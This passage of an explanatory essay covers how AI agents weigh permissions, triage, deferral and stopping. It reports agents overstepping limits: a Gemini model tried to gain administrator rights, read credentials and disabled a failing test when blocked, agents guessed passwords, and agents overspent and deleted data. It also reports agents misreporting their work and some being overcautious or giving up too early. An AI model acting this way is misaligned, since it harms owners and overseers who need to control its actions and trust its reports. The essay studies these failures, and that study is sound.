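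People may also approve an agent's actions without much thought. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

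One group of users approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | Rules written in advance |
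|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in their group. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all those attempts without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. All three groups felt similarly in control.

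The gap between the first and third groups is statistically significant, but the gap between the second and third could be due to chance once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment ended, but the results were similar without them. The simulation involved no real money or data, so people may have been more careless than they would be at home.

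The number of mistaken approvals is harder to determine. Yan counts an action as overreach if the original task didn't call for it, but the action is authorized once a user knowingly approves it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and they may well have been glad of it. Other approvals look less considered. Of 56 actions that people in the third group had said beforehand the agent should never take, they approved 24 when it asked. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the people who wrote rules saw fewer questions than those who approved every action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected.

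Careless approval changes the thresholds, because a question no longer settles the matter. Suppose the shop's developer always approves a change they want but also approves 40% of the changes they don't want, roughly the rate at which Yan's first group approved overreach. Asking is then worth

pB − 0.4(1 − p)L − k.

With B = 10, L = 90 and k = 2, the agent should ask only if p is between about 0.83 and 0.96, whereas with a careful developer it should ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.98. The ranges differ mostly at the lower end, where the developer probably doesn't want the destructive action and asking is risky because they might still say yes.

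Yan suggests that permission systems show people examples of what a rule would cover, offer narrower rules based on past approvals, and let reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown that the user can cancel. The countdown suits cases like the separate patch for the second parser, where a mistake would do little harm. It would be a poor choice for the credentials file, since a developer who is away from the desk can't cancel anything. If the agent thinks the developer probably wants to keep that file, it should mention the file in its closing message without offering to delete it. The developer can still ask for the deletion, but would have to think of it first.

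## Choosing among many problems and recording what is put off

An agent that finds a dozen real problems and has only an afternoon to work on them has to leave some unfixed, even if it could repair any of them and has permission to. Doctors face a similar choice after a large accident and call it triage, from the French *trier*, to sort.

### Medical triage

French medical services introduced triage to save as many people as possible with limited resources, according to *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Under START, a method that a California hospital and fire department developed in 1983, rescuers take less than a minute to tag each victim red (needs treatment immediately), yellow (can wait), green (can walk) or black (dead, or too badly hurt to save with the help available). The categories let rescuers send help to roughly the right people while knowing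 very little about each patient.

Treating the worst case first is not always best. Suppose a surgeon has two hours and five patients. One patient needs both hours to have a 20% chance of survival and would otherwise die. The other four need half an hour each, which would raise their chances from 50% to 90%. On average, 2.2 of the five survive if the surgeon treats the worst case (0.2 + 4 × 0.5), and 3.6 survive if the surgeon treats the other four (4 × 0.9).

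*Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* criticizes START for sorting patients by their current vital signs without considering how their condition will probably develop or how much help is available.

Triage aims to save the most lives only when demand overwhelms the service. In normal conditions, it aims to give each patient the best possible care, as *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* explains. *Emergency department triage* describes a rival principle, that everyone should have an equal chance of care, which would favor treating people in order of arrival. The people affected by software faults may have a claim to equal treatment, even though the faults themselves do not. An agent that only maximized total value could keep putting off a fault that locks out a shop's few blind customers.

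### Choosing within a budget

For an agent, triage means choosing a set S of problems that solves

maximize Σ v_i over the problems i in S, subject to Σ t_i ≤ T.

Here v_i is the value of fixing problem i compared with leaving it, t_i is the time the fix takes, and T is the time available. Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. Suppose the shop's developer gives the agent a list of four problems and asks it to do what it can.

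| Problem | Value | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the search page misses some products | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| B: the shop undercharges for shipping heavy parcels | 8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| C: the image library has a security hole | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| D: the script that sets up the tests is broken | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

With six hours, an agent that starts with the most valuable problem fixes A and then D, for 11 points. An agent that ranks problems by value per hour fixes B and C, for 15. The values are guesses, but they don't have to be exact here, because A and D would be the better pair only if A were worth more than 14 points.

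With five hours, choosing by value per hour gives the wrong answer. The agent fixes B, doesn't have enough time left for A or C, and spends an hour on D. This earns 9 points, while fixing A alone would earn 10.

As a safeguard, the agent can compare the value-per-hour selection with the single most valuable problem that fits, and take the better of the two. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Suppose the agent works down the list until a problem doesn't fit, then adds that problem anyway. Together, these problems are worth at least as much as any selection within the budget, so either the selection or the extra problem must be worth at least half of the best total. With only four problems, the agent can check all 16 combinations.

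David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center studied a harder version in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004). A Mars rover or a space telescope usually has more possible goals than it has time for. Planning programs at the time took a list of goals and reported failure unless they could achieve every one, much like an agent that is required to complete every task. Smith's method first estimates the resources each goal would take. It then treats the choice as an orienteering problem, in which a runner looks for the route that collects the most points within a time limit. The order matters because a rover that has driven to one rock is already close to the next. Similarly, an agent that has just read the shipping code can fix a second fault there with less effort.

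### Review time, blocked work and delay

The hours in the table don't include the developer's time to review each fix. Suppose A, C and D need 1, 1 and 0.5 hours of review, while B needs 3 because it changes what customers pay. If the six hours must cover both the agent's work and the review, B takes all six. The best choice is now to fix only A, which was not in the earlier selection.

Adding the agent's hours to the developer's assumes that both are equally scarce. If the agent can work all night but the developer has only two hours for review, the agent should fix A and C, for 17 points.

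Some problems block others. Suppose the agent can't test B or C until it has repaired the setup script, D. With seven hours, it should fix D first, even though D has the lowest value on the list, and then B and C, for a total of 16 points. With only six hours, it doesn't have time for all three, and the best choice is A and D.

Other problems get worse with time. Suppose fixing C is worth one point less for every hour before the agent finishes it. With six hours, fixing C and then B gives 4 + 8 = 12 points. Fixing B and then C gives 8 + 1 = 9, which is less than the 11 points for A and D. An agent can therefore pick the right problems and still lose a quarter of the benefit by fixing them in the wrong order.

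There is a simple rule for the order. If problem i loses w_i points per hour and takes t_i hours, putting i first delays j by t_i hours and loses w_j × t_i points. Putting j first loses w_i × t_j. So i should come first when

w_i/t_i > w_j/t_j.

The table summarizes the changes, each applied separately to the original list.

| Situation | Best choice | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours, original list | B and C, in either order | 15 |
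| The six hours include review | A | 10 |
| Seven hours, and B and C depend on D | D, then B and C | 16 |
| Six hours, and C loses a point per hour | C, then B | 12 |

### How software teams sort bugs

Mozilla's *Bug Triage*, written for the team that ships new releases, rates a bug's severity separately from its priority for repair. Severity runs from S1, which stops a release, to S4, which covers trivial faults. Priority runs from P1, fix in the current release cycle, through P3, the backlog, to P5, "Will not fix, but will accept a patch". Severity helps set priority but doesn't determine it. For example, a misspelled company name on the home page is a trivial fault, but the team might fix it first.

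Firefox teams must give every defect a severity, but a priority is optional. Under Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla*, a named person for each part of the browser looks through new bugs at least once a week so that nobody misses a critical fault, even if most of the others wait. When a team realizes it will never get to a bug in the backlog, it lowers the bug to P5 or closes it as "won't fix". If a bug is real but nobody knows how to proceed, the team marks it "stalled", which takes it off the triage list. Software removes the mark when someone contributes a patch.

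This sorting is itself a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues report that Mozilla handles around 300 bug reports a day. Sorting them at two minutes each would take ten hours.

Priorities also change. *Bug Priority Change Prediction* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research on Apache Software Foundation projects, in which about 8% of bugs changed priority, mostly within days of the report. Developers give reasons such as a dependency on another bug, a heavy workload and business needs. In one case, a participant lowered a bug from the top level but admitted to being unsure. An agent that copies priorities from a bug tracker is therefore relying on provisional human judgments.

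### Can agents prioritize?

The evidence on agents is thin. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, asked four models to assess 384 real security vulnerabilities. The models judged whether attackers were already exploiting each one, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it would do, and how much harm it would do to the organization and to people. A standard decision tree then turned these answers into one of four decisions:

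- Track: monitor the vulnerability and put off action unless the situation changes.
- Track*: monitor it more closely.
- Attend: take some action, such as a partial safeguard.
- Act: fix or isolate it immediately.

All four models tended to overstate the risk, and three of them overstated it more often than they judged it correctly. This error defeats the purpose of triage, because a list on which nearly everything is urgent doesn't show what to do first. However, the models are well out of date, and some, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small. *TianoForge* (2026) uses a language model to reject invalid bug reports, find duplicates, set priorities and assign developers, but its dataset contains only 75 bugs.

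Other benchmarks test how agents divide a limited budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget of output or tool actions for each set. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. The researchers also ran each model on every problem separately, at several budget levels, and used the results to calculate the best division of the shared budget and the score the model could have expected from it.

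The calculated division did better in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. For example, with tools and the smaller budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 of six abstract reasoning problems, compared with 4.92 under the best division. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since the calculation used results that no agent could know in advance. But the models also made clear mistakes. With the smaller budget, four of the six models missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent the budget on others. With the larger budget, four models missed them most often because they gave up partway through.

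Without tools, models were also less accurate on the last problem than on the first, although the order was random. They seem to have used the budget on problems in the order they were given. One remedy was to make an agent look briefly at every problem before working further on any. This helped all three models tested on programming, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average from 2.60 to 4.10 problems. It sometimes hurt in the other two subjects, where a brief look probably revealed less about which problems deserved more work.

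In *R³-Bench*, every problem is worth one point, so the agent never has to choose between a valuable problem and an easy one. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that choice, with a contest of 12 programming problems in which harder problems are worth more. Agents have a fixed budget of credits for computation and tests. The best agents scored about 15 out of 54 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and usually won, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was confident about. GPT-5-Codex occasionally reached 29 points, so the researchers attribute its low average to excessive caution rather than a lack of skill. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

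Agents can also fail by never starting a task. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that arrive while they are busy with earlier ones, all on one shared computer. With 20 tasks, five systems scored 13 to 23 percentage points lower than when they did each task separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time and never started 48% of them, while Claude Opus 5 started them all. A fixed rule of running two tasks at once came within four points of the best policy that let the agent manage its own workload.

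*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) assigns a price to each action, including escalation to a human, and tests whether agents choose differently as the budget changes. None of these benchmarks gives an agent a list of faults in a real codebase, with different values, dependencies and risks from delay, and then checks which it fixes and which it puts off. A developer who wants good triage from an agent should therefore supply the priorities, or at least ask to see the agent's ranking before it starts.

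### What a deferral record should contain

When an agent puts a problem off, someone else has to be able to pick it up without repeating the investigation. A useful record describes the problem, the evidence for it and the risk of waiting. It also explains why the agent didn't fix the problem, who should decide, and what should bring the matter up again. For the shop's second date parser, the record might look like this:

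| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | The monthly reports read 03/04/2026 as March 4. They use their own copy of the date parser, with the same fault as the invoice importer. |
| Evidence | I ran the reports' parser on 03/04/2026 and got March 4. I did not run a full report. |
| Risk of waiting | Invoices dated from the 1st to the 12th can land in the wrong month. The next report goes out on 1 May. |
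| Why I didn't fix it | You asked about the importer only, and someone may be correcting the reports by hand. |
| Who decides | You, after checking with whoever prepares the reports. |
| Look at this again | On 28 April, or earlier if anyone edits either parser. |

If the agent has no authority to open a ticket, it can put this record in its closing message. The evidence entry should include what the agent did not check, particularly since agents often misreport their own work. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, argues in a blog post that maintainers learn more from the prompt and the conditions under which an agent worked than from a polished report. These details help maintainers judge whether the agent had enough context and really tested its conclusion.

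The last entry, the condition for returning to the problem, is easy to leave out, but without it the problem is revisited only if somebody happens to read the record. A good condition is one that a program can check, such as a date or a change to a file. *Wait For It* (2019) found that 5% of programmers' notes about unfinished work described work that had to wait for something, such as a feature missing from another part of the program. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) describes a tool that automatically finds and removes notes about unfinished work once they are obsolete.

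### Whether postponed work gets done

Those notes are usually code comments marked with words such as TODO or FIXME. Researchers call them self-admitted technical debt, because the programmer admits leaving a shortcut or a gap for later. According to *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, the study that coined the term found that developers later removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of this debt.

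Developers sometimes remove a comment without doing the work it describes. Fiorella Zampetti and colleagues reported in 2018 that 20 to 50% of such comments disappeared only because developers deleted the whole class or method around them. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that developers deliberately dealt with between an eighth and a half of what they had put off, though this estimate is rough because the studies covered different projects. Developers also sometimes finish the work and forget to delete the comment.

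Filing a ticket doesn't guarantee that the problem will be fixed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that only 54% of the issues filed for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had been closed, and 3,965 were still open. The VS Code team keeps the code editor's backlog down partly by closing old reports in bulk, including 5,951 in December 2025.

Much of this neglected work probably never mattered, and leaving it undone may have been right. But an agent should not assume that a postponed repair will happen. If the chance is 40%, postponing the repair is closer to dropping it than to doing it. That is acceptable for merging the two parsers, but for the security hole the agent should name a person and a date for the fix.

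### Too many reports

The main objection to recording everything is that agents can produce reports much faster than people can read them. Open-source maintainers already have this problem. A popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, by one security expert's estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some now get hundreds at once. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions. Ježek's Czech news report *AI hlášení chyb jako DoS útok na správce open-source projektů* describes how one user sent more than a hundred machine-written reports within ten minutes to QEMU, a program that simulates computers. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all would take at least 25 hours.

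Maintainers also receive many unwanted patches. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had labeled as slop, meaning low-quality AI output. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and usually gave no reason for rejecting them. Some of the reasons they did give were concrete, such as code that failed to build, but others were only a feeling that the work looked like AI. The label is therefore not a reliable measure of quality. In a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

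Maintainers disagree about contributors' motives. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, thinks most contributors are trying to help, and that the effort of contributing used to filter out weak submissions. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many want to impress employers. Armin Ronacher, who works on the coding agent Pi, found that some people did not know their agents had filed reports. He also noticed that some agents' instruction files seem to encourage filing issues.

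But many of the reports describe real faults. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that a growing share were of high or critical severity. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for ten years or more in widely used code also became several times as frequent. If agents had kept quiet to spare the maintainers, many of those vulnerabilities would still be unfixed.

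Reporting a doubtful fault is reasonable when the developer gets three reports a month, but much less so when there are three hundred, because each false alarm delays the response to a real one. Intensive care units face a similar dilemma. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* notes that admitting too many patients is generally better than admitting too few, but does harm once the unit is overwhelmed.

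The remedy is to check and sort findings before sending them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This moves the work of checking and sorting from the maintainers to the people who ran the tool.

The shop's agent is in a better position than a stranger's agent, because the developer asked it to work there and will read its closing message anyway. Even so, a hundred sessions a month that each turn up four problems would produce 400 notes, many about the same credentials file. The agent should first look for an existing record and update it instead of writing a new one. Because the developer may stop reading early, the closing message should put the security hole first and the faulty reports second,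 in a sentence or two each, with the full records below. The credentials file and the failing shipping test can share a line at the end.

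## When to stop working

An agent overuses resources when it spends more time, computing power or money on a task than the result is worth. Much of the money goes on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that AI companies charge for. Overuse takes three main forms:

- **Persisting when blocked.** The agent keeps trying although nothing it can do will work. If the shop's date parser sits in a folder that the agent has no permission to change, the fiftieth attempt to save the fix will fail like the first.
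- **Polishing when done.** The date fix works, but the agent goes on renaming variables and rearranging functions.
- **Acquiring too much.** The agent rents a large server to run 42 tests that would take seconds on the developer's laptop.

An agent can use too many resources without exceeding its authority. A developer who gives an agent a cloud account has authorized it to rent servers, but the agent can still rent far too many. Agents can also waste money by running idle, one of the complaints in the Reddit posts on which the MANDATE taxonomy is based.

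### The value of one more step

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied how long a program should compute before it acts, for example when choosing a move in the board game Othello. Their answer was that it should act once no further computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing.

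If the program looks only one step ahead, the value of a computation is

E[max μ_i after the step] − max μ_i now − c,

where μ_i is the expected value of option i, c is the cost of the step and E is the average over what the step might reveal. A step that can't change the program's choice has a value of −c. Running the same passing tests a fifth time is usually a step of this kind.

The same reasoning applies to repeated repair attempts. Suppose a fix is worth 100 points and each attempt subtracts 4. The first attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, and the chance halves after each failure because the agent tries its best ideas first.

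| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 4 | No |

The agent should therefore give up after three failures. This plan fixes the fault only 32% of the time, but it is worth 21.5 points on average. The 12 points already spent are no reason to make a fourth attempt, because the agent can't get them back.

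Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. Suppose that after the third failure it could use 4 points to run a test that reproduces the fault. If the test raises the next attempt's chance of success to 0.3, the two steps together use 8 points and gain 30 on average. An agent that considers only the next step would skip the test, because the test alone fixes nothing.

In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues prove that, in their model, the one-step rule can be wrong when it favors stopping but not when it favors continuing. Before stopping, the agent should therefore also consider whether several more steps together might be worthwhile. Stopping is certainly right if the rule would also favor it in every situation that could follow, as in the table, where the chances only fall. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses one-step lookahead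 despite the same weakness because it keeps the calculation manageable.

Even an agent that follows the best possible stopping rule will sometimes work for a very long time. Suppose it is comparing two explanations of a fault with a test that points to the right one two times in three. Two such tests contradict each other in 4 of 9 cases, which leaves the agent with as much reason to test again as before. Hay and colleagues show that the average number of steps can't exceed the value of knowing the truth divided by the penalty for each step. If knowing the truth is worth 20 points and the penalty is 4, the average is at most five steps, but a single run has no upper limit. Someone who can't accept the rare long run needs a fixed limit as well.

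### Agents that know they are stuck

Agents often keep working long after further steps have stopped being useful. Chen and colleagues tested agents on bugs that were absent, and also added eleven kinds of obstacle to 102 repair tasks. Six of these obstacles required outside help, such as source files that the agent could not change. Three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, and two cleared after one or two failed calls. Each run could last up to 80 steps.

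For each obstacle that needed outside help, the researchers specified what evidence would show an agent that it was stuck. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had that evidence by the fifth step. The system had refused its edit, the files belonged to the administrator, and its attempt to change their permissions had failed too. The agent then tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and continued until it ran out of steps.

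Chen and colleagues ran each task with and without a tool for handing over to a human. These are the results for obstacles that needed outside help, across eight models:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent saw enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average number of calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
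| Runs that hit the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents in both conditions needed only about 7.5 steps to see the evidence, so diagnosis was not the problem. Even without the tool, agents could end a run by submitting their work as unverified. The tool came with an instruction to hand over lasting faults, so the permission to stop may have mattered as much as the tool itself. The abstain-or-fix prompt in FixedBench gave similar permission, but a prompt that only tells an agent to persist does not.

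The share of runs that hit the limit fell most in the most persistent models, by 36.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 40.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 73.3 for Kimi K2.5. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never hit the limit, even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B mostly ignored the tool, asking for help in only 19.7% of runs.

For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness. When a run's record contained a telling pattern of errors, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. On a separate set of tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each request, and the share of tasks the agent then completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent's results on tasks without obstacles barely changed.

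Every unsafe request that the researchers detected, such as guessing an administrator's password or removing a test, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This is partly expected, since most of a typical run came after that point. Still, an agent that stops on time has fewer chances to do something dangerous.

The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent submitted an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared by itself. Terra's success rate on such faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the drop was not statistically significant. If an operation takes little time or compute, an agent should retry it a few times before giving up, because temporary faults are common.

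Handing work over well is a separate skill from knowing when to stop. An AI judge rated 74.1% of the requests for help as having enough information to act on. Agents almost always explained what had blocked them and what they needed, but in 35.7% of requests they did not fully explain what they had already done or tested.

### Polishing clean code

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when code is good enough by repeatedly asking them to refactor it, a request with no natural end. The programs were 50 short, clean solutions to standard programming problems and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked Codex or Claude Code to refactor each program ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. With five models, this came to 3,000 turns.

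Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. Later turns added code and made its parts depend more on each other, but did not make it much simpler. Yet agents left the code alone in only 454 turns, about 15%. None of the five models reliably stopped after one round of cleanup. On the short programs, the first turn without an edit was turn 3.2 on average for Claude Opus 4.8 and about turn 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three GPT models usually kept editing until around the tenth and last turn.

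Before first stopping, Sonnet changed 8.2 times as many lines as the original program contained, and GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many. GPT-5.4's figure covers all ten turns, because it never stopped earlier on these programs. The ratio sounds more dramatic than it is because some of the programs were very short. For the shortest, which had 13 lines, it amounts to about 400 lines added, deleted or altered. On the student projects, which had at least 1,395 lines, the models changed between 0.47 and 0.88 times the original length, which at the upper end is still more than a thousand lines to review.

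An agent could resume editing after it had stopped. Opus stopped earliest, but when the developer asked again, it made further changes totaling 6.7 times the original length. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say that no change was needed. A keyword search identified those statements, so some may be false matches, such as a remark that most of the code was already fine.

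The researchers also tried a simulated expert who gave concrete directions, and agents then changed even more before stopping. They count this as further evidence of over-compliance, but an agent that carries out a concrete direction is doing its job, so the result is weak evidence of whether agents know when to stop. A test of GPT-5.5 on a single program is more informative. Higher reasoning effort led the model to undo and redo more of its own work.

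### Is obeying a repeated request overreach?

When a user repeatedly asks an agent to "refactor further," the agent is authorized to keep refactoring. It would overreach if it also changed what the program does, since that is no longer refactoring.

Jiang and colleagues think a good agent should decline at once or stop after one useful pass. Their simulated developer, which they call "semi-adversarial", is meant to represent a novice who can't tell whether the code still needs work. A real developer who asks a third time may dislike something about the code without being able to name it. A flat refusal would not help that person, who also owns the code and pays for the tokens.

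People who ask for refactoring normally assume that the code can still get better. A developer who learned that it probably can't would often stop asking, so an agent that silently keeps editing follows the wording of the request but not its purpose. The best response is to say that the code is in good shape and ask what the developer wants to achieve. Agents asked for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 turns in which they made no edits. If the developer still wants changes, the agent should make them.

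### Runaway bills

An agent can repeat an expensive mistake thousands of times before anyone looks. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In the case, which involved no attacker, a financial company's agent was reconciling accounts when it met a damaged record and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent kept running, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a total cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

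InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that rented too much computing capacity. Its operator gave it full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly reran its setup instructions, which duplicated everything. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which Amazon eventually reduced to $1,894. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

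Slow waste can cost more than a sudden loop. *Aaaand It's Gone* (exploringchatgpt) cites a Financial Times report that one Amazon project went unnoticed for five months as it ran up a $1.8 million bill, 860% over budget. The project reportedly never launched successfully, and Amazon called such cases isolated experiments. Smaller losses are probably more typical. *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a $1,000 weekend coding session that a software executive discovered while at dinner.

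None of these cases shows how often agents waste money. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real damage. At least 65 involved deleted data or code, while only a few involved financial harm (10 in one place in the paper and 19 in another). But companies have little reason to publicize an embarrassing bill, and many may never separate wasted tokens from useful ones.

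Billing alerts are a poor defense against fast mistakes. InfoQ explains that Amazon's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, while its activity log records server rentals within minutes. An operator can therefore catch a runaway agent much sooner by monitoring its rentals rather than its spending. Denying the agent permission to rent large servers is safer still.

Churchill wants a spending ceiling that halts the agent, rather than a dashboard that someone checks later. That would have limited the damage in the accounting case. But a sudden halt can also cause harm, such as leaving the shop's nightly backup paused. The harness should warn the agent before it reaches the ceiling and hold back a small part of the budget so that the agent can restart the backup, shut down any servers it rented and write a closing message.

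### Budget-aware agents

A budget-aware agent considers what it has used and what it still needs. The simplest way to build one is to show it its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces a tracker that reports the used and remaining budget for each tool in every round. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the prompt goes further and tells the agent to decide before each step how many tokens it will use, and to keep to that number. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) puts hard limits on tool calls and tokens.

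An agent that knows what resources it has left still has to estimate how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. The researchers recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run one turn at a time to the model that produced it. At every turn, the model had to either give a range for the resources it would still need or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repair and managing warehouse stock.

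All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, in each of the 20 combinations of model and task type. Being good at a task did little to improve the estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software tasks, the most of any model, but its ranges contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. On runs that eventually failed, models still rated success as more likely than not after using 60% of the budget, and they typically warned of failure only in the last fifth. An agent that uses such estimates to calculate the value of computation will keep working for too long.

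Their warnings were still useful. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that a model had declared impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task. Suppose 100 tasks cost $2 each in tokens and 40 of them fail. Stopping early would save between $22 and $51 and lose between 1.6 and 4.2 solved tasks. It comes out ahead if a solved task is worth less than about $5, even with the smallest saving and the largest loss, and loses money if a solved task is worth more than $32, even with the largest saving and the smallest loss. This estimate leaves out any damage a stuck agent might do if it continued.

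### When spending freely makes sense

A programmer's hour costs far more than $32, so that calculation favors letting many coding agents finish even when they seem likely to fail. Some companies have gone much further. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes an Nvidia vice president whose team spends far more on computing than on its employees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers tokens worth about half their base salary. Such spending can be reasonable if a team's discoveries are valuable enough.

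Other companies have started to limit their AI spending. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped it at $1,500 per employee per month. One analysis found that the heaviest corporate users were spending about $7,500. 赵's Chinese news report *企业AI账单失控* cites the consultancy Bain, which found that some companies had cut costs by 10 to 20% with AI, but that many had increased their spending before the savings arrived. These figures don't measure how much of that money companies waste. A cap per employee also doesn't distinguish an agent looping on a damaged record from one closing a dangerous security hole.

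A valuable result justifies more attempts, but often fewer than one might expect. In the earlier example, where the chance of success halves after each failure and every attempt costs 4 points, the limit rises slowly with the value of the fix:

| Value of the fix | Attempts worth making | Most the agent should spend |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 36 |

A fix worth a hundred times as much as another justifies only three times the effort, because each failed attempt is evidence that the next will fail too.

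An agent has much more reason to keep trying when failures reveal little about the next attempt. If every attempt had a fresh 5% chance of producing a fix worth 100 points, each would gain 5 points on average and use 4, so the agent should continue however often it had failed. It would need 20 attempts on average and use 80 points. Searching through many unrelated ideas can be like this. But retrying the same edit in a folder that the agent can't change has no chance of success, so even a very valuable fix can't justify another attempt.

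## How to measure whether an agent chose well

A test that counts only unauthorized actions would give a perfect score to an agent that never acts, even though such an agent would be useless. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes this fault in an existing benchmark for web agents, whose score falls when an agent exceeds its permissions but never when it does less than they allow. Counting only finished tasks is no better, because an agent can finish every task and still delete things nobody asked it to touch.

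Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested agents for both errors. They built 1,000 sets of tasks, each with four versions of the same job that use similar tools and steps. In one version the job looks risky but is authorized, like deleting a folder called "payments" that the shop's developer made for practice. In another it looks routine but requires a forbidden action. These are four of the 17 systems they tested:

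| System | Risky-looking authorized jobs completed | Routine-looking unauthorized jobs handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

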